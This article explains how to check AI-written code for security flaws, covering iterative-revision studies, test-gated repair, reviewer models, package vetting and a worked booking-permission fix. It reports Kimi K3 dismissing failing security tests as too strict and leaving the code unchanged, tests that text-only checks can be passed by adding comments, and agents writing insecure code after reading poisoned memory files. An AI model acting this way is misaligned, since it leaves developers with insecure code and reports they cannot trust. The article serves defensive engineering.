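Revising code with an AI model can make it less secure, even when the model is asked to improve security. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) tested programs over ten rounds of changes. Models asked to improve security often fixed obvious flaws but added new ones, and later rounds tended to introduce more vulnerabilities than early rounds. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found that security got worse in 28.6% of cases with GPT-4o even when the prompt explicitly asked for stronger security. For example, a model may remove a validation check while improving something else.

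These revision experiments used older models, so they don't show whether the best models of 2026 would do the same. But even with newer models, more work doesn't automatically produce safer code. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and produced the most code that was both working and secure.

Al Mamun and Uddin's system, SecGent, limits the damage by testing every revision before accepting it. The system writes a functional test and a security test before it writes the program. Let *f* and *s* be 1 if the current program passes the functional and security test respectively, and 0 if it fails. A revision with results *f′* and *s′* replaces the current program only if

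f′ ≥ f, s′ ≥ s and f′ + s′ > f + s

The system therefore rejects a revision that fixes the security flaw but breaks the feature. Repairing code under this rule increased the share that was both working and secure by up to 6.7% relative to the same system without feedback, mostly by restoring lost functionality. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92.1% of the whole system's code was both working and secure, compared with 81.2% for a plain request. The security test covers only one type of weakness, so a revision could still introduce another.

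### Tests that try the attack

A good security test carries out an attack and checks what happens. Wu and colleagues' experts found that many existing tests only searched the program's text, so adding certain comments could sometimes make a program pass. To rule this out, the researchers pasted the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed their new tests. A maintainer can do a simpler check by running each new security test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the repaired code, where it should pass.

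Testing a fix against one attack isn't enough, because a fake fix may block only that attack. A project should also test variants of the attack and, as Biolo and colleagues did, hide some of the tests from whoever writes the fix, including a coding agent. An agent's own tests are a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues found that when Kimi K3's tests revealed a security problem, it tended to treat the test as too strict and leave the code unchanged.

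Tests miss attacks nobody thought of and effects nobody measured. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password check for the web framework Django that gave the right answers but returned faster in some cases. An attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames existed.

### A second model or a human expert

Al Mamun and Uddin also had one agent write code and another approve or reject it, for up to three rounds. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 81.2% to 87.9% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 51.7% to 59.1% on average across four open models. The reviewing agent had no special security instructions, so a reviewer with such instructions might catch more flaws.

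A model can also judge a finished fix. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities that Lbath and colleagues cite, a model's judgment agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. The model's judgment is therefore useful for deciding which fixes to examine first, but it isn't enough on its own to justify closing a vulnerability report.

Using a different model as the reviewer may help. The best of the six agents in Wu and colleagues' study wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of tasks, while at least one of the six succeeded on 44.0%. Someone would still have to identify the secure solution, and all six failed on 56% of tasks. Different models can also miss the same flaws, as in Belozerov and colleagues' tests, so their agreement is limited evidence that code is safe.

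The reviewer should judge the code without relying on the first agent's account of it. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) gave agents malicious files of project notes and found that the agents wrote insecure code whether or not they had flagged the files as suspicious.

A human expert who knows the project can notice that a requirement is wrong, which none of the automated checks can do reliably. But it is hard to say how many flaws experts catch. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one AI-assisted programme and all the Linux kernel fixes that another agent had adapted for older versions, but these figures don't measure how often reviewers missed a flaw. Experts have limited time, so it makes sense for them to focus on code that controls access, handles secrets or takes payments.

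### Checking packages

A package needs separate checks because its code comes from someone else and may run as soon as the developer installs it. The steps below follow mainly from known attacks, not from experiments that measured how much each step helps:

1. **Confirm the name.** The maintainer should find the package through its developers' own website or documentation. A page in the registry isn't enough, because an attacker may have registered a name that models invent.
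2. **Check the publisher.** The registry page should point to the developers' real repository, and the same people should have published earlier versions. This won't reveal a stolen account.
3. **Check the version and its advisories.** The version should exist in the registry and have no known serious flaw. Tools such as npm audit and pip-audit compare a project's packages with public lists of vulnerabilities, but they can't warn about a flaw that nobody has reported.
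4. **Pin the version.** The project should record exact versions, including those of indirect dependencies. According to research that Andročec cites, an npm package relies on an average of 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.
5. **Wait before adopting a new release.** A delay of a few days gives other people time to discover a malicious version.

Filtering warnings by severity in the third step can miss known flaws. In Andročec's study, pip-audit reported 676 known flaws without a severity rating, so a project that blocked only "high" warnings would have let all of them through. Some warnings concern code that the project never uses.

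Delaying installation of new releases would have protected users from the malicious Nx packages and the unauthorised Cline release, which were removed within a day. But security fixes should be exempt from the delay. Lbath and colleagues found that, for vulnerabilities the US agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days. A project can test such fixes and install them promptly. In one study they cite, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, and only 3% of the updates broke the build.

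### Is checking the wrong approach?

In February 2026, Livshits argued in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that using AI to check AI-written code can't provide strong security. The most valuable vulnerabilities often depend on a long chain of unusual conditions, and a large program has more possible paths than any tool can explore. A checker may therefore find nothing because it never reached the flaw. Defenders also have a limited budget and must avoid disrupting the live system, while an attacker can focus on one target for as long as it takes, perhaps with a better model. Next year's models may also find flaws in code that passes today's checks.

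Livshits's alternative is to enforce security rules while the model writes. For example, the system could require a bounds check before every array access, or clean all outside text before it appears on a web page. This is difficult with a model that writes one token at a time, because an unfinished program may look unsafe when the check just hasn't been written yet. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which generate the whole program together, so software can apply the rules to all of it. He points out that most security fixes are small and local. The paper proposes this design but doesn't test it.

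He is less hopeful about formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a precise specification. One such system, Astrogator, verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones, but a person has to confirm the specification and handle the unresolved cases. Developers who accept whatever an agent writes are unlikely to do either carefully.

The best objection to Livshits's method is that fixed rules work only for protections that someone can define in advance. Every program needs to stay within its memory, but the rule about who may cancel a tennis booking differs from club to club. Models already do best on memory errors and much worse on rules that the code doesn't show, so the method would help least with some of the most difficult flaws, which still need tests and review.

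Imperfect checking can also help defenders if they search their own code first. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many vulnerabilities in their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier, compared with 1.6 times for third parties. The time from disclosure to attack did not noticeably shorten. This suggests that owners have benefited more than attackers so far. It doesn't show how many flaws remain, so Livshits is still right that an unsuccessful search proves little.

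Good evidence supports fixed rules where they apply. Memory-safe languages prevent many memory errors by design, and a project can use them without waiting for a new kind of model. Lbath and colleagues report that the share of Android vulnerabilities involving memory safety fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, the strongest evidence for any of the 15 measures they assessed. A project can use such rules where possible and check whatever they don't cover.

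### One access-control fix and its checks

In Wu and colleagues' main tests, only 18.3% of attempts at access-control tasks both worked and were secure. Suppose a member of the sports club discovers that she can cancel other people's bookings. The maintainer writes down the rule that members may cancel only their own bookings, while committee members may cancel any. She then asks an assistant for a fix. The first check below is its suggestion, and the second follows her rule:

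```python
# Suggested: trusts a member number sent by the visitor
if booking.member_id != int(request.form["member_id"]):
    abort(403)

# Correct: uses the account that is logged in
if booking.member_id != current_user.id and not current_user.is_committee:
    abort(403)
```

The page normally sends the visitor's own member number, so a simple test passes. But a visitor can change that number to the booking owner's, and the suggested code will then allow the cancellation.

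Suppose the work on this fix involves several other mistakes too. The maintainer starts with the cheapest checks:

| Check | Mistake it catches | Why the earlier checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Package lookup | The fix imports a permissions package that doesn't exist | This is the first check |
| Static scanner | The fix pastes the booking number into an SQL query | The package lookup doesn't examine the project's code |
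| Attack tests with variants | The ownership check trusts the visitor's member number | The scanner has no rule about who owns a booking |
| Tests of normal use | The assistant's next version stops committee members from cancelling bookings | The attack tests check only that the page refuses strangers |
| Second model, with the written rule and the whole project | The page for moving a booking to another time has no ownership check | The tests cover only cancellations |
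| Review by the maintainer | Coaches should be able to cancel their teams' bookings | The written rule doesn't mention coaches |

Any of these checks could fail. The second model might overlook the other page, and the attack tests work only if someone thinks to change the member number. The maintainer also has to rerun the tests after each repair, because the assistant may fix one mistake and bring back another. Once she has decided what coaches may do, she adds a test for that rule so a later change can't break it unnoticed.
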